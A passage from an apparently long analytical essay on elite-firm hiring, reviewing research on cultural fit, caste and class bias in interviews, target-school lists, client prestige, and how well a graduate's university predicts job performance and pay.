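Chatman's research gives this some support if fit means shared work values, but the argument is much less convincing if fit means shared hobbies. According to Rivera, people leave these firms for better work-life balance, more interesting work, or more money at a hedge fund, and some of the turnover is built into the promotion system. Sharing hobbies with colleagues doesn't address any of these causes. Rivera suggests that selecting people who are devoted to their leisure activities could even backfire, because the job leaves so little time for them.

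Shukla followed graduates into their jobs using career histories from a major employment platform. Graduates from disadvantaged castes, the group that fared worse in interviews, stayed about 15% longer in their first jobs than other graduates, against an average of a little over two years. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to have been promoted, against an average promotion rate of 68%. If interviewers had been good at spotting people who would stay and do well, the group they favored should have done better on at least one of these measures.

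This is evidence against the retention defense, but it isn't conclusive. People may stay in a job because they expect other employers to reject them, not because it is a good match. Promotion is a better measure, but the comparison is still between average hires. Showing that one group faced a higher hiring standard would require comparing the people who were barely hired, and Shukla couldn't identify them. The promotion gap was about as large in the most selective tenth of jobs, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. About 45% of the graduates also left their first job during the period studied. If the ablest advantaged-caste graduates left soonest for better jobs, the figures make those who stayed from the other group look better by comparison than they should.

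### Do clients demand it?

Client trust is a stronger justification for hiring on polish than retention is for hiring on cultural fit. *Differentiation and discrimination* (Ashley and Empson, 2013), which draws on 127 interviews at six leading London law firms, explains the reasoning most clearly. Most clients can't easily tell excellent legal advice from merely good advice, so they judge by things like a lawyer's accent, dress and university. A firm that wants to charge high fees therefore has a commercial reason to hire people who seem upmarket, even if it loses some able lawyers. Ashley and Empson think this is why firms that compete hard for talent still discriminate by class.

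One interviewee, a paralegal, described applicants with the best qualifications, including Oxford or Cambridge degrees, who had failed because their accents were slightly different. Recruiters at one firm trying to raise its standing had begun recruiting mainly from the Russell Group of leading universities. A partner there thought people who had taken less conventional routes often made better lawyers, but said a firm had to be brave to hire them.

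Among the lawyers interviewed at the six firms, the share who had gone to fee-paying schools ranged from 18% at one firm to 79% at another, and the firms with the largest shares also made the highest profits per partner. A firm with a wide mix of clients said it wanted an equally wide mix of lawyers, and it had the lowest profits of the six. An upmarket image may bring in money, or, as Ashley and Empson point out, profitable firms may find it easier to attract graduates of prestigious universities. Six firms are too few to tell which. The firms' own staff also helped choose the interviewees, and the study relies on what people inside the firms said about clients' preferences, which it didn't measure directly. It shows that many lawyers believe clients care about class, and that they act on the belief.

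If the lawyers are right about clients, that would justify attention to polish but not the airplane test. Some of Rivera's interviewers confused the two, like the banker who reasoned that a candidate he hit it off with could "hit it off with anybody". But an interviewer who rows and gets on well with another rower learns very little about how that person would handle a client who has never rowed. Lawyers relied on fit most, even though they see clients least in their first years. In Shukla's data, the caste gap after interviews was about 30 points both for jobs that dealt with clients, such as consulting, and for jobs that didn't, such as software engineering. A wish to please clients can't explain the gap in jobs that didn't deal with them, which made up three-quarters of the total.

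Even the case for selecting on polish is weaker if interviewers are right that a firm can coach client manner. These firms already train their recruits intensively, so they could teach client manner to an able candidate who lacks it. Rejecting the candidate makes sense only if the coaching costs more than the lost ability is worth to the firm, and neither Rivera nor Ashley and Empson measured that.

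Ashley and Empson later interviewed recruiters and senior managers at a management consultancy, an investment bank, two law firms and two accountancy firms, according to Bayes Business School's *Why City firms struggle to challenge elitism*. They found that exclusion was based mainly on education, though more superficial judgments also played an important part. The resulting article, *Understanding Social Exclusion* (2015), reports that just under 40% of new entrants to leading law firms had gone to fee-paying schools, compared with about 7% of the population. At elite accountancy firms, fewer than 30% of new professional staff came from non-selective state schools, which educate almost 90% of people in England and Wales.

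These figures don't isolate the effect of interviews. Just over 40% of Cambridge undergraduates had also gone to fee-paying schools, according to Ashley and Empson's earlier paper. A law firm that recruited only at Cambridge could therefore draw 40% of its recruits from those schools even if its interviewers ignored accent and manner. To measure the effect of interviews, researchers would need to know the backgrounds of all applicants at each round, as Shukla did for caste.

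Expectations about fit may also affect who applies. LSE's *Barriers to entry* describes a study for a British government commission in which researchers interviewed 55 people at ten leading law and accountancy firms about what they meant by talent. The researchers had found in earlier work that vague definitions encouraged firms to fall back on signs of middle-class status. Ashley, Sommerlad and Duberley (2015) add that students from poorer families seem to rule themselves out because they expect not to fit in. If so, even round-by-round records would understate the effect of these preferences, because such students never apply.

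## Why employers keep short lists of schools

A firm that recruits on twenty campuses knows that other campuses have able students too. Employers and researchers give three reasons why it doesn't look for them. First, evaluating applicants is expensive, and a higher share of applicants from listed schools are strong. Second, clients may judge a firm by where its staff studied. Third, a firm that is always on a campus can make the students there want to work for it. These reasons have different implications. A better test of ability, for example, would save evaluation time but wouldn't impress a client who never sees the scores.

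### The cost of finding a strong applicant

Weinstein interviewed consultants and university careers staff about how recruiting works and built a mathematical model from what they described. In the model, each firm has one vacancy and recruits at one university. Some of the students there are strong and the rest are weak, and a weak hire would lose the firm money. Students don't know which kind they are, so both kinds apply. Recruiting then goes as follows:

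1. Each firm chooses a campus and announces a wage.
2. Students see the wages on offer at their university, and each applies to one firm. A higher wage attracts more applicants.
3. The firm evaluates its applicants one at a time, in random order, and pays the same cost for each. It hires the first strong one and stops.

If a share p of the students are strong, the firm needs about 1/p evaluations to find one. Suppose an evaluation costs $1,000. Finding a strong hire then costs about $2,000 on a campus where half the students are strong, and $20,000 on a campus where one in twenty is. The firm's expected profit is:

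expected profit = (1 − e^(−pz)) × (v − w − c/p)

Here z is the average number of applicants, so the first bracket is the chance that at least one of them is strong. The second bracket is the firm's gain from a hire, which is the worker's value v minus the wage w and the cost of finding that worker, c/p, where c is the cost of one evaluation.

Firms prefer campuses where p is high, but as more of them recruit there, they bid up the wage and each gets fewer applicants. Eventually a less selective campus, with lower wages and more applicants per firm, is just as profitable. Below some value of p, no firm recruits on a campus, even if the strong students there would accept the lowest wage they could get elsewhere.

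In this model, the proportion of strong students can matter more than the number. A state university with 30,000 students, 5% of them strong, has 1,500 strong students, while a college with 2,000 students, half of them strong, has 1,000. If evaluating candidates were free, or if the main expense were a fixed cost of visiting each campus, firms would spread across campuses according to the number of strong students, and the state university would get more recruiters. The college can attract more recruiters only because evaluating each candidate is costly.

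The model also explains why a university's neighbors matter. Weinstein imagines two regions, each with 180 strong students and 200 weak ones. Both have a university with 100 strong and 100 weak students. In one region, its only competitor has 80 strong and 100 weak students, so firms prefer the 100-and-100 university. The other region has a small college with 80 strong students and no weak ones. Firms prefer that college, so fewer of them recruit at the 100-and-100 university and its graduates earn lower wages, although its students are no different from those at its counterpart in the first region.

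### Equally selective schools, different recruiters

To test this prediction, Weinstein measured a university's selectivity by the share of its students with high math scores on the SAT or ACT admissions tests. Penn State, Miami University in Ohio, Texas A&M and the University of Georgia are nearly identical on this measure, at 16% to 17%. But Penn State ranks 70th in its region, Miami 38th, Texas A&M 28th and Georgia 9th. If evaluation costs drive recruiting, Georgia should attract more firms than its selectivity alone would suggest, and Penn State fewer.

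Recruiting data from 39 finance and consulting firms fit this pattern. In the published paper (2018), Weinstein reports that among universities of median selectivity, those with a better regional rank were twice as likely to attract a consulting firm, and wages were 4% higher. In the 2017 working paper, the effect was weaker for finance firms than for consultancies.

Universities in the East have a harder time attracting recruiters. At the University of Texas at Austin, where just over a quarter of students had high math scores, the predicted chance that a given consulting firm recruited there was about 19%. An eastern university needed about 56% of its students to have high math scores, roughly the share at Tufts, near Boston, to have the same chance.

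Sometimes a firm visits both kinds of school but offers different jobs at each. Weinstein (2017), in *University Selectivity, Initial Job Quality, and Longer-Run Salary*, gives the example of McKinsey, which in 2016 hired Tufts graduates as research analysts but not as entry-level consultants. McKinsey did recruit consultants at Austin, which *U.S. News* ranked below Tufts nationally.

Weinstein considered other explanations for the regional pattern. Local clients might prefer graduates of locally admired universities, so a Dallas office would want Texas A&M graduates to please its clients. To check this, Weinstein looked separately at consultancies that send staff to clients anywhere in the country. Regional rank mattered at these firms too, though local clients' tastes should matter much less to them. Employees may also recruit from the universities they attended. That would sustain the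 pattern, but it doesn't explain why offices outside the East hired from less selective universities in the first place.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The estimated effect was smaller with some other statistical methods, and with a different map of regions it was no longer statistically significant for typical universities. More seriously, a firm could produce much the same pattern without considering evaluation costs, by picking the top few schools near each office from a magazine's ranking. Rivera found that firms usually do choose campuses from prestige rankings. So the data are good evidence that firms compare a school with its neighbors, but weaker evidence that they have worked out how long their lists should be.

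Weinstein also estimated how large the evaluation cost would have to be to explain where firms recruit. For the East, the estimate was 9% of the extra value a strong graduate produces in finance or consulting compared with other work. If that extra value is $50,000 over five years, each evaluation costs $4,500. Finding one hire then costs about $14,500 at Fordham University in New York, where 14% of students had high math scores, and about $3,500 at MIT, where 86% did.

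The people who read résumés and interview candidates are expensive, which helps explain why these costs seem high for that work. McKinsey once billed a government client about $164,000 a week for four consultants and some advice from senior staff, or very roughly $700 an hour for each consultant. A former consultant guessed that recruiting one business-school graduate cost about $100,000 in total. Weinstein inferred the evaluation cost from firms' choices of campus, not from their accounts, so if firms also favor selective schools because clients admire them, the estimate will include some of that preference as evaluation cost.

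Cheaper evaluation should lead firms to recruit from more schools. In the 2018 version, Weinstein estimates that halving the cost of evaluation, perhaps with software that screens applicants, would raise the share of hires from universities outside the most selective quarter by 27%. This is a relative increase (a share of 10% would become 12.7%), so most of the concentration would remain.

### When a cheap test can replace the list

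A made-up example shows what a firm gives up by using a list, and when it could do without one. Suppose 500 students from listed schools apply for a job, and 10% of them (50) are strong. Another 10,000 people apply from everywhere else, and 1% of them (100) are strong. The firm can tell for certain whether someone is strong, but only by interviewing them for an hour.

The firm needs about 10 hours of interviews to find each strong applicant in the listed pool and about 100 hours in the open pool, although the open pool contains two thirds of the strong applicants.

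Now suppose the firm has a cheap test that 60% of strong applicants and 5% of weak ones pass. If everyone in the open pool takes it, 60 strong applicants and 495 weak ones pass. Of these 555 people, 10.8% are strong, a slightly higher share than among untested applicants from the listed schools. The test rejects 40 strong applicants, but the 60 who pass still outnumber the strong applicants in the listed pool.

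This works because the test is just accurate enough. The odds that an applicant is strong are 1 to 99 in the open pool and 1 to 9 in the listed pool, so the test has to improve the odds elevenfold to match the listed pool. Strong applicants pass it twelve times as often as weak ones. If 10% of weak applicants passed instead of 5%, only 5.7% of those who passed would be strong.

The staff time a test takes matters as much as its accuracy, because the firm has to test 10,000 people. The table shows how many hours staff spend on testing and interviews for each strong applicant the firm finds in the open pool. In every row, 60% of strong applicants pass the test. For comparison, interviewing everyone in the listed pool takes 10 hours per strong applicant.

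| Weak applicants who pass | Strong share among those who pass | Hours if the test takes no staff time | Hours at 1 minute per test | Hours at 10 minutes per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7% | 17.5 | 20.3 | 45.3 |
| 5% | 10.8% | 9.3 | 12.0 | 37.0 |
| 2% | 23.3% | 4.3 | 7.1 | 32.1 |

With the original test, the open pool matches the listed pool only if each test takes less than about 16 seconds of staff time. That is possible if the test is scored automatically, but not if someone has to read an essay. If each test takes ten minutes, the open pool needs three times as much staff time as the listed pool, even when the test is very accurate. Building the test also takes time. If it took 200 hours, that would add more than three hours for each of the 60 strong applicants found, although the firm could spread those hours over several years of hiring.

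The firm could also give the test to applicants from the listed schools. About 30 strong applicants and 22 or 23 weak ones would pass, and at one minute per test the firm would spend only about two hours for each strong person it found. A good test therefore reduces the time needed to find each strong person in both pools, but the listed pool still takes less time than the other.

Whether the firm should recruit beyond its listed schools then depends on how many people it needs. If it wants 20 hires and most people accept its offers, the listed schools have enough strong candidates. If it wants 40 and half the strong candidates go to rivals recruiting on the same campuses, the listed schools will supply only about 25, and the firm has to look elsewhere or accept weaker candidates.

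Whether a short list makes sense also depends on whether the firm wants people who are good enough or the best it can find. In Weinstein's model, all strong workers are equally productive, so a firm that has found one gains nothing by looking for another. In many jobs, though, the best people are worth far more than the competent ones. If strong applicants vary in the same way in both pools, about 13 of the best 20 are in the open pool. A firm that hires only from the list will miss those 13, however carefully it chooses among the 50 people it can see.

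The 1% and 10% in this example are invented, and few firms know the real figures, because they learn little about people they never interview. A firm could get a rough estimate by testing and interviewing a random sample from the open pool, but it would need a few hundred interviews, since at a 1% rate even 300 would turn up only about three strong people.

Résumé screening also seems to have become a worse test. *‘Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA’ in hiring* (Angelo, 2026) reports that AI-written résumés have made many applications look alike, and that some recruiters have gone back to university prestige to tell them apart. In the example, if AI help raised the share of weak applicants who passed a one-minute test from 5% to 10%, the time needed to find a strong applicant in the open pool would rise from 12 hours to 20.

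This may be part of the reason for a recent return to short lists. In a 2025 survey of more than 150 companies by Veris Insights, a recruiting research firm, 26% recruited from a short list of schools, up from 17% in 2022. Recruiters also mentioned the cost of sending staff to campuses around the country, and Angelo also cites a renewed preference for people near the office and less interest in diversity programs. The survey can't show how much each of these mattered. But the return to short lists complicates the prediction that software will widen recruiting by making applicants easier to evaluate, because software has also made it much easier for a weak applicant to send a good application.

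### Reassuring clients

The London lawyers in Ashley and Empson's study believed that clients judge a firm by where its staff went to university. If clients do, a firm can charge more for graduates of famous universities whether or not those graduates do better work, and it won't drop its list because of evidence that school prestige predicts performance poorly.

The anthropologist Karen Ho makes a version of this argument about Wall Street in *Liquidated* (2009). Ho took a job at Bankers Trust in 1996, was laid off within about six months, and later interviewed more than 100 people, starting with former colleagues. Bernstein's profile of Ho for Princeton's alumni magazine, *Margaret Mead meets Morgan Stanley*, explains what she calls the "halo effect" of Princeton and Harvard. If bankers are the smartest people in the country, people should believe what they say about the market, and their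 bonuses look deserved. Ho points out that banks lay people off quickly in a recession but keep recruiting at their usual campuses, and takes this as a sign of how much they depend on the universities' names.

Banks also have more ordinary reasons to keep recruiting in a recession. Junior analysts leave so quickly that a bank needs replacements even when it is shrinking. A bank that skips a campus for a year may also find that students have lost interest when it returns. Ho's observation fits these reasons as well as it fits the halo explanation.

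Binder, Davis and Bloom (2016) also conclude in *Career Funneling* that leaders of top firms value graduates of famous universities partly for the impression they make on clients and competitors. The universities benefit too, since well-placed graduates help with marketing and donations. But the researchers interviewed students and recent graduates, so their account of how firms behave is an interpretation that the interviews didn't test.

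The halo theory, in which bankers need impressive biographies to win over clients, can't be the whole explanation, because banks also recruited from elite universities for jobs with little or no client contact. Ho's job at Bankers Trust was to advise other departments on strategy and efficiency, and Bernstein says that banks hired risk managers from the same universities. Banks may have thought elite graduates were more capable, or they may just have been used to hiring them.

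We lack evidence from the clients themselves. Ho's account, like Ashley and Empson's, relies on people inside the firms, who might exaggerate clients' snobbery because it gives them a commercial excuse for a preference they already have. A direct test would be to show potential clients the same proposal with different staff biographies and ask which team they would hire and how much they would pay. Weinstein's comparison of consultancies doesn't settle the question, because it concerns regional reputations and Harvard is famous throughout the country.

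Even if clients do care about pedigree, it isn't clear that they care about that of the youngest team member. A company that hires McKinsey already has McKinsey's name as reassurance, and a senior partner usually makes the pitch. Pedigree probably matters more at a small, little-known firm, where clients have little to go on besides the biographies on its website.

### Making students want the job

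Firms visit campuses to persuade students as well as to choose among them. At Harvard in the mid-1990s, shortly before Ho's fieldwork, about 45% of seniors took part in recruiting each year, and half of the 300 or more companies that came were banks or consultancies, according to Chen's *Corporate Finance Attracts Class of '95*.

Ho went to these events as a graduate student at Princeton. In an excerpt that Bernstein reprints, a vice president at a Goldman Sachs session told the audience "You are all so smart!", and a recent Harvard graduate warned that people who spend time with dumb people learn dumb things. Afterwards, students stood two or three deep around each banker, waiting to talk and collect a business card. At later events, recruiters used their short list of schools as a selling point, telling students that they hired from only five.

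To find out how this affects students, Binder, Davis and Bloom interviewed 56 Harvard and Stanford students and recent graduates in 2013 and 2014, and described four steps by which students with very different interests ended up considering the same few jobs.

Only two of the 56 students had any basic knowledge of Wall Street finance when they arrived, and both had learned it from parents who worked there. None knew anything about consulting. One had thought a career in finance meant being a bank teller or an accountant.

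When recruiting season began at Stanford, consulting firms held information sessions from the first day of classes and closed applications about two weeks later. Students used to winning competitions saw their smartest friends competing for these jobs and applied too. One Harvard graduate had been heading for a career in government but applied to banks out of a "fear of missing out" and had an internship by sophomore year.

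As graduation approached, students worried about whether they would do something worthy of their degree and whether they had any useful skills. Banks and consultancies addressed both worries. They were hard to get into, so an offer was an achievement, and they promised to train people who had studied English or history.

Finally, students began to judge other jobs against these. A Stanford graduate who cared about education decided not to train as a teacher, feeling that people couldn't "just be a teacher" after Stanford. A Harvard student defined a mediocre firm as one that didn't come to Harvard, and was more skeptical of any firm that recruited at a state school. If many students think this way, a firm could lose some of its appeal at Harvard by recruiting more widely.

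Some firms buy more prominence than others. Stanford's career center sold companies silver, gold and platinum levels of access to students. Technology companies paid the computer science department for a place at its career fair and the right to hold information sessions, which took place about ten times a week in the fall. One Harvard student said the careers office there had a section for consulting, a section for finance, one for all nonprofit work, and one called "other".

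The interviews are good evidence that recruiting affects what students know about and admire, but they can't show how many students it diverts. The researchers began by contacting business, finance and law clubs, whose members were probably more interested in these careers than other students, though they later looked for people with other plans. They also didn't compare these students with students at a similar university that firms didn't visit. Technology firms recruit more heavily at Stanford than at Harvard, and Stanford students in the sample were more likely to be considering technology jobs, but that could also be because Stanford is in Silicon Valley and attracts people who already like computers.

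In a Harvard student newspaper's survey of seniors in the class of 2014, which Binder and colleagues cite, about 31% of respondents were going into finance or consulting, but only about 6% wanted to be in either field ten years later. Far more named health, research or starting a company. This suggests that most of those entering finance or consulting weren't following a long-held ambition. They needn't have been misled, though, since a student who wants to start a company at thirty might sensibly spend two years being paid well to learn about business first.

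Pay is the obvious alternative explanation for where graduates go. Vadnos (2026), in *How Corporate Recruiters Took Over Campus*, reports that 58% of Ivy League graduates go into business, finance, consulting or technology, where the median salary is almost twice the national median. Vadnos argues that recruiting matters too, and quotes a 2023 Stanford graduate who arrived hoping to work on global poverty and spent two years at McKinsey, "never really satisfied". But high pay and heavy recruiting usually come from the same firms, so a count of where graduates go can't separate their effects. The number of available jobs also matters. The share of Harvard seniors entering finance and consulting fell by half after the 2008 recession and then partly recovered.

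Firms now recruit earlier, including at schools outside the Ivy League. The Independent Florida Alligator's *Wall Street wants UF students earlier than ever* (2026) reports that finance recruiting at the University of Florida begins as early as sophomore year, so students have to start preparing as freshmen. A bank that recruits sophomores has only about one year of college grades to go on, so it has to rely more on the admissions office's judgment. It also reaches students before most have had time to learn about other careers.

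Some of this effort cancels out. A consultancy that stopped giving dinners at Harvard would probably lose recruits to its rivals, but if they all stopped, each might hire about as many people as before and save the money. According to Angelo, McKinsey has recently gone the other way, with in-person events at a shortlist of 20 universities. Binder and colleagues worry about the employers who can't afford to compete, including small companies, schools and public services, which students may hardly hear about in the weeks when they choose a career.

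Persuading students to apply is a good reason to spend more time on some campuses than on others, but a much weaker reason to ignore applications from everywhere else. A student at an unlisted university who applies through the firm's website already wants the job, so the firm only has to decide whether to read the application.

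## Whether a graduate's university predicts job performance

A short list of target schools saves money only if those schools have a higher share of people who will do the job well. Comparing the performance ratings of a firm's Harvard graduates with those of its other employees can give the wrong answer, because the firm has ratings only for people it chose to hire. This selection can hide a real advantage or create a false one. Some large employers, including Google, have analyzed their own hires in this way.

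### Why staff records can mislead

Range restriction weakens correlations measured only among people a firm has hired, as it did among the candidates Holt Halliday had already screened. Suppose that among all of a firm's applicants, university selectivity has a correlation of 0.30 with how well they would perform. Selectivity then accounts for 9% of the variation in performance (the square of 0.30).

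Now suppose the firm hires mainly from the top of the range, so that selectivity varies only half as much among its staff as among its applicants. Halving the spread cuts the variation that comes from selectivity to a quarter, from 9 units to 2.25. The other 91 units stay as they were. Selectivity now accounts for 2.25 units out of 93.25, or 2.4%, and the square root of that gives a correlation of about 0.155. In general:

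correlation among hires = u × r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

In this formula, r is the correlation among applicants and u is the spread among hires divided by the spread among applicants. The formula assumes that the firm chose hires directly on university selectivity, and that each extra point of selectivity predicts the same difference in performance at every level.

A partner who found a correlation of 0.155 among the firm's hires might decide that the university hardly matters, even though it had been useful for choosing among applicants. A firm that hires from only one university will find no correlation.

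Performance ratings add noise because supervisors often disagree. Some jobs have more objective measures, such as a fund manager's returns or a lawyer's billings, but most employers have only supervisors' opinions. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlate at about 0.61 in ordinary jobs and 0.46 in management. Random disagreement of this size would reduce the 0.155 further, to about 0.12.

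Bias can also work the other way, by inflating the link between university and job ratings. Supervisors usually know where their staff studied, and one who admires Princeton may rate a Princeton graduate generously or give them the best projects. The university's name would then predict ratings even if it had nothing to do with the quality of the work.

Firms also hold applicants from unlisted schools to a higher standard, so the ones they hire are unusually good. Suppose a firm scores interviews from 1 to 10, adds three points for a listed school and hires everyone who reaches 9. Graduates of listed schools need a 6 in the interview and others need a 9. If interview scores are evenly spread, hires from listed schools average 8 and the others average 9.5. Suppose also that each interview point adds one point of performance and attending a listed school adds one more. Hires from listed schools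 will then perform at 9 on average and the others at 9.5. The firm's records would show graduates of listed schools performing slightly worse, even though they would outperform other applicants with the same interview scores.

### Students on consulting projects

One way around these problems is to study people before any employer has chosen among them. Taras and colleagues (2020), in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, followed 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries as they worked for two months in international online teams on consulting projects for real companies. The researchers tracked the quality of their work and skills such as leadership, cooperation and command of English, according to a summary by New York's society of accountants (NYSSCPA, *Workers From Elite Schools Perform Better, But Only Slightly*, 2020).

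After adjustment for age, gender and year of study, students from higher-ranked universities did slightly better, and only on some measures. Overall performance rose by 1.9% for every 1,000 places higher a university stood in Webometrics, a ranking of more than 30,000 universities. The gap between a top university and one 10,000 places lower was 19%.

Few employers choose between candidates that far apart. At the same rate, the performance of graduates from universities 300 places apart would differ by about 0.6%, and from universities 50 places apart by about 0.1%. Taras and colleagues compare this with pay. Graduates of the ten top American colleges earned an average of $72,160 early in their careers, 47% more than graduates of ten colleges in the City University of New York system. That doesn't prove employers overpay, since a small improvement in performance may be worth a lot in some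 jobs. But when a firm is choosing between graduates of two well-ranked universities, the ranking alone predicts little difference in performance.

The students from higher-ranked universities had higher scores on tests of cognitive ability, better English and more international experience. They also wrote better and knew more about the project's subject, which could be a result of teaching. They were no more motivated or hard-working than the others. Some of them concentrated on the task at the expense of their teammates, and they were more prone to conflict and less likely to identify with the team. They weren't more arrogant, though, and tended to rate themselves more modestly than some students from lower-ranked universities did.

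The 1.9% is an average over a range of about 20,000 places, and performance may not improve evenly across that range. If the most able students are concentrated in the top fifty universities, a straight line fitted to all 294 would understate the differences near the top, which are what matter to a consultancy. Webometrics is also a poor measure of what recruiters mean by prestige. It relies heavily on a university's web presence and research output, so a small, highly selective college can rank below a large state university. The 1.9% also isn't a correlation, so we can't compare it directly with the predictive validity of a test or an interview.

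The participants were also students working on a two-month project, with no salary or promotion at stake. Some of the gap may reflect better English, which helps in an international team but wouldn't separate two American applicants. The study is good evidence that a university's rank has some relation to performance across universities worldwide, but much weaker evidence that Princeton graduates make better consultants than Rutgers graduates.

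### Evaluations and promotions at two Japanese manufacturers

*University Prestige, Performance Evaluation, and Promotion* (Araki, Kawaguchi and Onozuka, 2015) uses the personnel files of two Japanese manufacturers, each with between 6,000 and 8,000 employees in Japan. Few researchers get access to such files. They record each person's university, position on the promotion ladder, and yearly evaluations from about 2004 to 2010. The study covers only male graduates in white-collar jobs, because there were few women and they were usually on a different career track.

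The measure of prestige is a cram school's index of how hard each university is to get into. The index has a national average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the economics department at the University of Tokyo scores 70. Staff at Company A averaged about 62, with a standard deviation between 7 and 8 in most grades. Because they were already a selected group, the results probably understate how well the index would predict job performance among applicants.

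Among men with the same rank and length of service at Company A, those from more prestigious universities got slightly better evaluations. About a quarter of all evaluations were in the top two grades that supervisors used, and ten extra points of university prestige raised the chance of getting one of those grades by about 3 percentage points. At Company B, which made car parts, the estimate was a little under 2 percentage points and too imprecise to distinguish clearly from zero.

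Promotions differed much more. At Company B, about 45% of first-rank employees from the most prestigious national universities were promoted in a given year, compared with 22% of those from the least prestigious private ones. At Company A, a man whose university scored ten points higher in prestige was promoted to the first management grade at nearly twice the rate of another man with the same past evaluations. Prestige mattered less and evaluations mattered more for promotion two grades above that. A man with consistently high evaluations was promoted at about twice the rate of one with average evaluations, while ten points of prestige raised the rate by about a quarter.

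Araki and colleagues conclude that graduates of elite universities rise quickly mainly because they perform better, but their figures support a weaker claim. A gap of 3 percentage points in evaluations is too small to explain a near doubling in the rate of promotion, and the researchers found that near doubling after controlling for evaluations. Most people got the same middle grade, so the managers may have known things about these men that the grades didn't record. Supervisors also graded people against targets set at the start of the year, so if they set harder targets for Tokyo graduates, the grades would understate the difference in performance. But the managers may also simply have preferred Tokyo graduates, and we can't tell from the files which explanation is right.

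### How an employer learns

The same files let Araki and colleagues estimate how quickly a company stops relying on the university's name. They used the employer learning model, in which a firm starts with a guess about a new hire based on education and revises it each year in light of the person's work. After n years, the firm's best estimate of the person's ability is:

estimated ability = (m + n × k × z) / (1 + n × k)

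Here m is what the firm expected from someone with that university's degree, and z is the person's average performance over the n years, minus what the firm would expect from their education and experience. The speed of learning, k, is the variance of ability among people with the same education divided by the variance of year-to-year luck. If people from the same university differ a lot in ability and a year's results depend little on luck, k is large and the firm learns fast.

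The formula is a weighted average in which, after n years, the university's name has a weight of 1/(1 + nk) and the record of work has the rest. The weights are equal after 1/k years, when the firm's uncertainty about the person, measured by variance, has also halved.

Suppose this takes three years. A firm expects a graduate of a famous university to perform at 70 and a graduate of an obscure one to perform at 60, but both perform at 66 every year. The table shows how the firm's estimates converge.

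| Years observed | Weight on the university | Estimate, famous university | Estimate, obscure university |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 75% | 69 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 68 | 63 |
| 9 | 25% | 67 | 64.5 |

The 2015 draft estimated a halving time of two to four and a half years for most promotions at the two companies, but 17 years for one promotion at Company A. The published article, Araki, Kawaguchi and Onozuka (2016), gives a range of about three to six years. The economist Fabian Lange had earlier estimated about three years, using American survey data.

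The model is also meant to separate two reasons a university's name might be useful. It treats any effect that fades with time as signal and any that lasts as skill. By this measure, skill mattered more than signal for promotion to entry-level management at both companies. But the researchers acknowledge that the lasting effect would also include any natural ability that helped people pass the entrance exam. The model would also count lasting favoritism as skill, for example if senior managers from Tokyo kept promoting other Tokyo graduates for thirty years.

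The firms that rely most on school lists gain little even if they quickly learn how good their recruits are. Most recruits leave within four years, which may be about when the firm has learned as much from their work as it assumed from their degrees. These firms may also discover that they overrated a Harvard graduate, but not that they underrated someone they never interviewed.

Studies of other employers are older and give mixed results. *Relationships Between University Characteristics and Early Job Outcomes of Accountants* (Colarelli, Dean and Konstans, 1991) found that the characteristics of new American accountants' universities generally had no relation to their job performance, but that graduates of wealthier, higher-status universities were more likely to get offers from prestigious firms. Firms may have favored university names that didn't predict performance, but range restriction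 could also explain the pattern, because these accountants had all been good enough to get hired. *College Quality and Employee Job Performance* (Bowman and Mehay, 2002) covers officers in the US Navy. Among those in administrative jobs, graduates of private colleges got better appraisals than other officers, whether or not the college was selective.

### Whether the pay advantage lasts

Pay is easier to measure than performance, and economists often use it as a substitute. If a university's name only gets graduates into better first jobs, their pay advantage should shrink as employers see their work, but if they are more productive, it should last.

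Weinstein tested this with a survey of Americans who finished college in 1993, comparing people with the same admissions-test scores who attended equally selective universities with different regional ranks. One year after graduation, students with scores in the top quarter earned about 12% less if their university ranked 35 places lower in its region. Ten years after graduation, the gap was 1.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

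This comparison is unusually informative because it separates access to employers from the selectivity of the university. It suggests that recruiters were passing over people about as able as those they hired, and that the labor market later corrected this. Going back for another degree doesn't explain why the gap closed, since graduates of the lower-ranked universities were no more likely to do so. Moving to a region where their university ranked higher doesn't explain it either, because the gap also closed among people who stayed.

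The ten-year estimate is imprecise, however, and the data are consistent with anything from a remaining gap of about 8% to a small advantage for the graduates who started out behind. Weinstein also notes that high scorers from the lower-ranked universities seemed somewhat more likely to work for businesses than for government or nonprofits. If pay rises faster in business, some of the convergence may be due to that rather than to employers learning about ability.

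In China, the pay advantage of elite-university graduates seems to come back. In *Employer Learning and the Dynamics of Returns to Universities* (2019, revised June 2026), Démurger, Hanushek and Zhang found that these graduates start with a substantial premium, which falls quickly in the first years and begins to return in mid-career. This held after they took admission scores into account. The pattern came entirely from people who entered college after 1999, when China began a large expansion of higher education.

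Démurger and colleagues think this fits a version of the learning model in which an employer knows more about its own staff than other employers do. A firm may stop paying for the degree once it sees how its young engineers perform, but consider the university's name again when they come up for management jobs, in which nobody has yet seen them work. In the Japanese results, by contrast, prestige mattered less at the higher grades. Chinese employers may rely on the name for longer, or the elite universities may have produced better managers, and pay data can't distinguish between these explanations.

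Pay can also rise without any improvement in ability. *Prestige Matters* (Sekhri, 2020) compared Indian students who had just made the cut-off for an elite public college with students who had just missed it. The two groups were nearly identical when they applied and did equally well in their final college exams, but the graduates of the elite colleges earned more. Exams don't measure everything a college might give its students, such as confidence or useful contacts. Still, an employer who treats a graduate's high salary as proof of ability may just be copying another employer's opinion of the college.

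### How other selection methods compare

Even if a university's name has some predictive validity, an employer needs to know whether something else predicts job performance better. For many years the standard estimates came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarized 85 years of research. Sackett and colleagues revised them in 2022. The table compares the two sets of estimates. Validity varies between workplaces, so the last column gives a low value that validity should exceed in about nine in ten workplaces.

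| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

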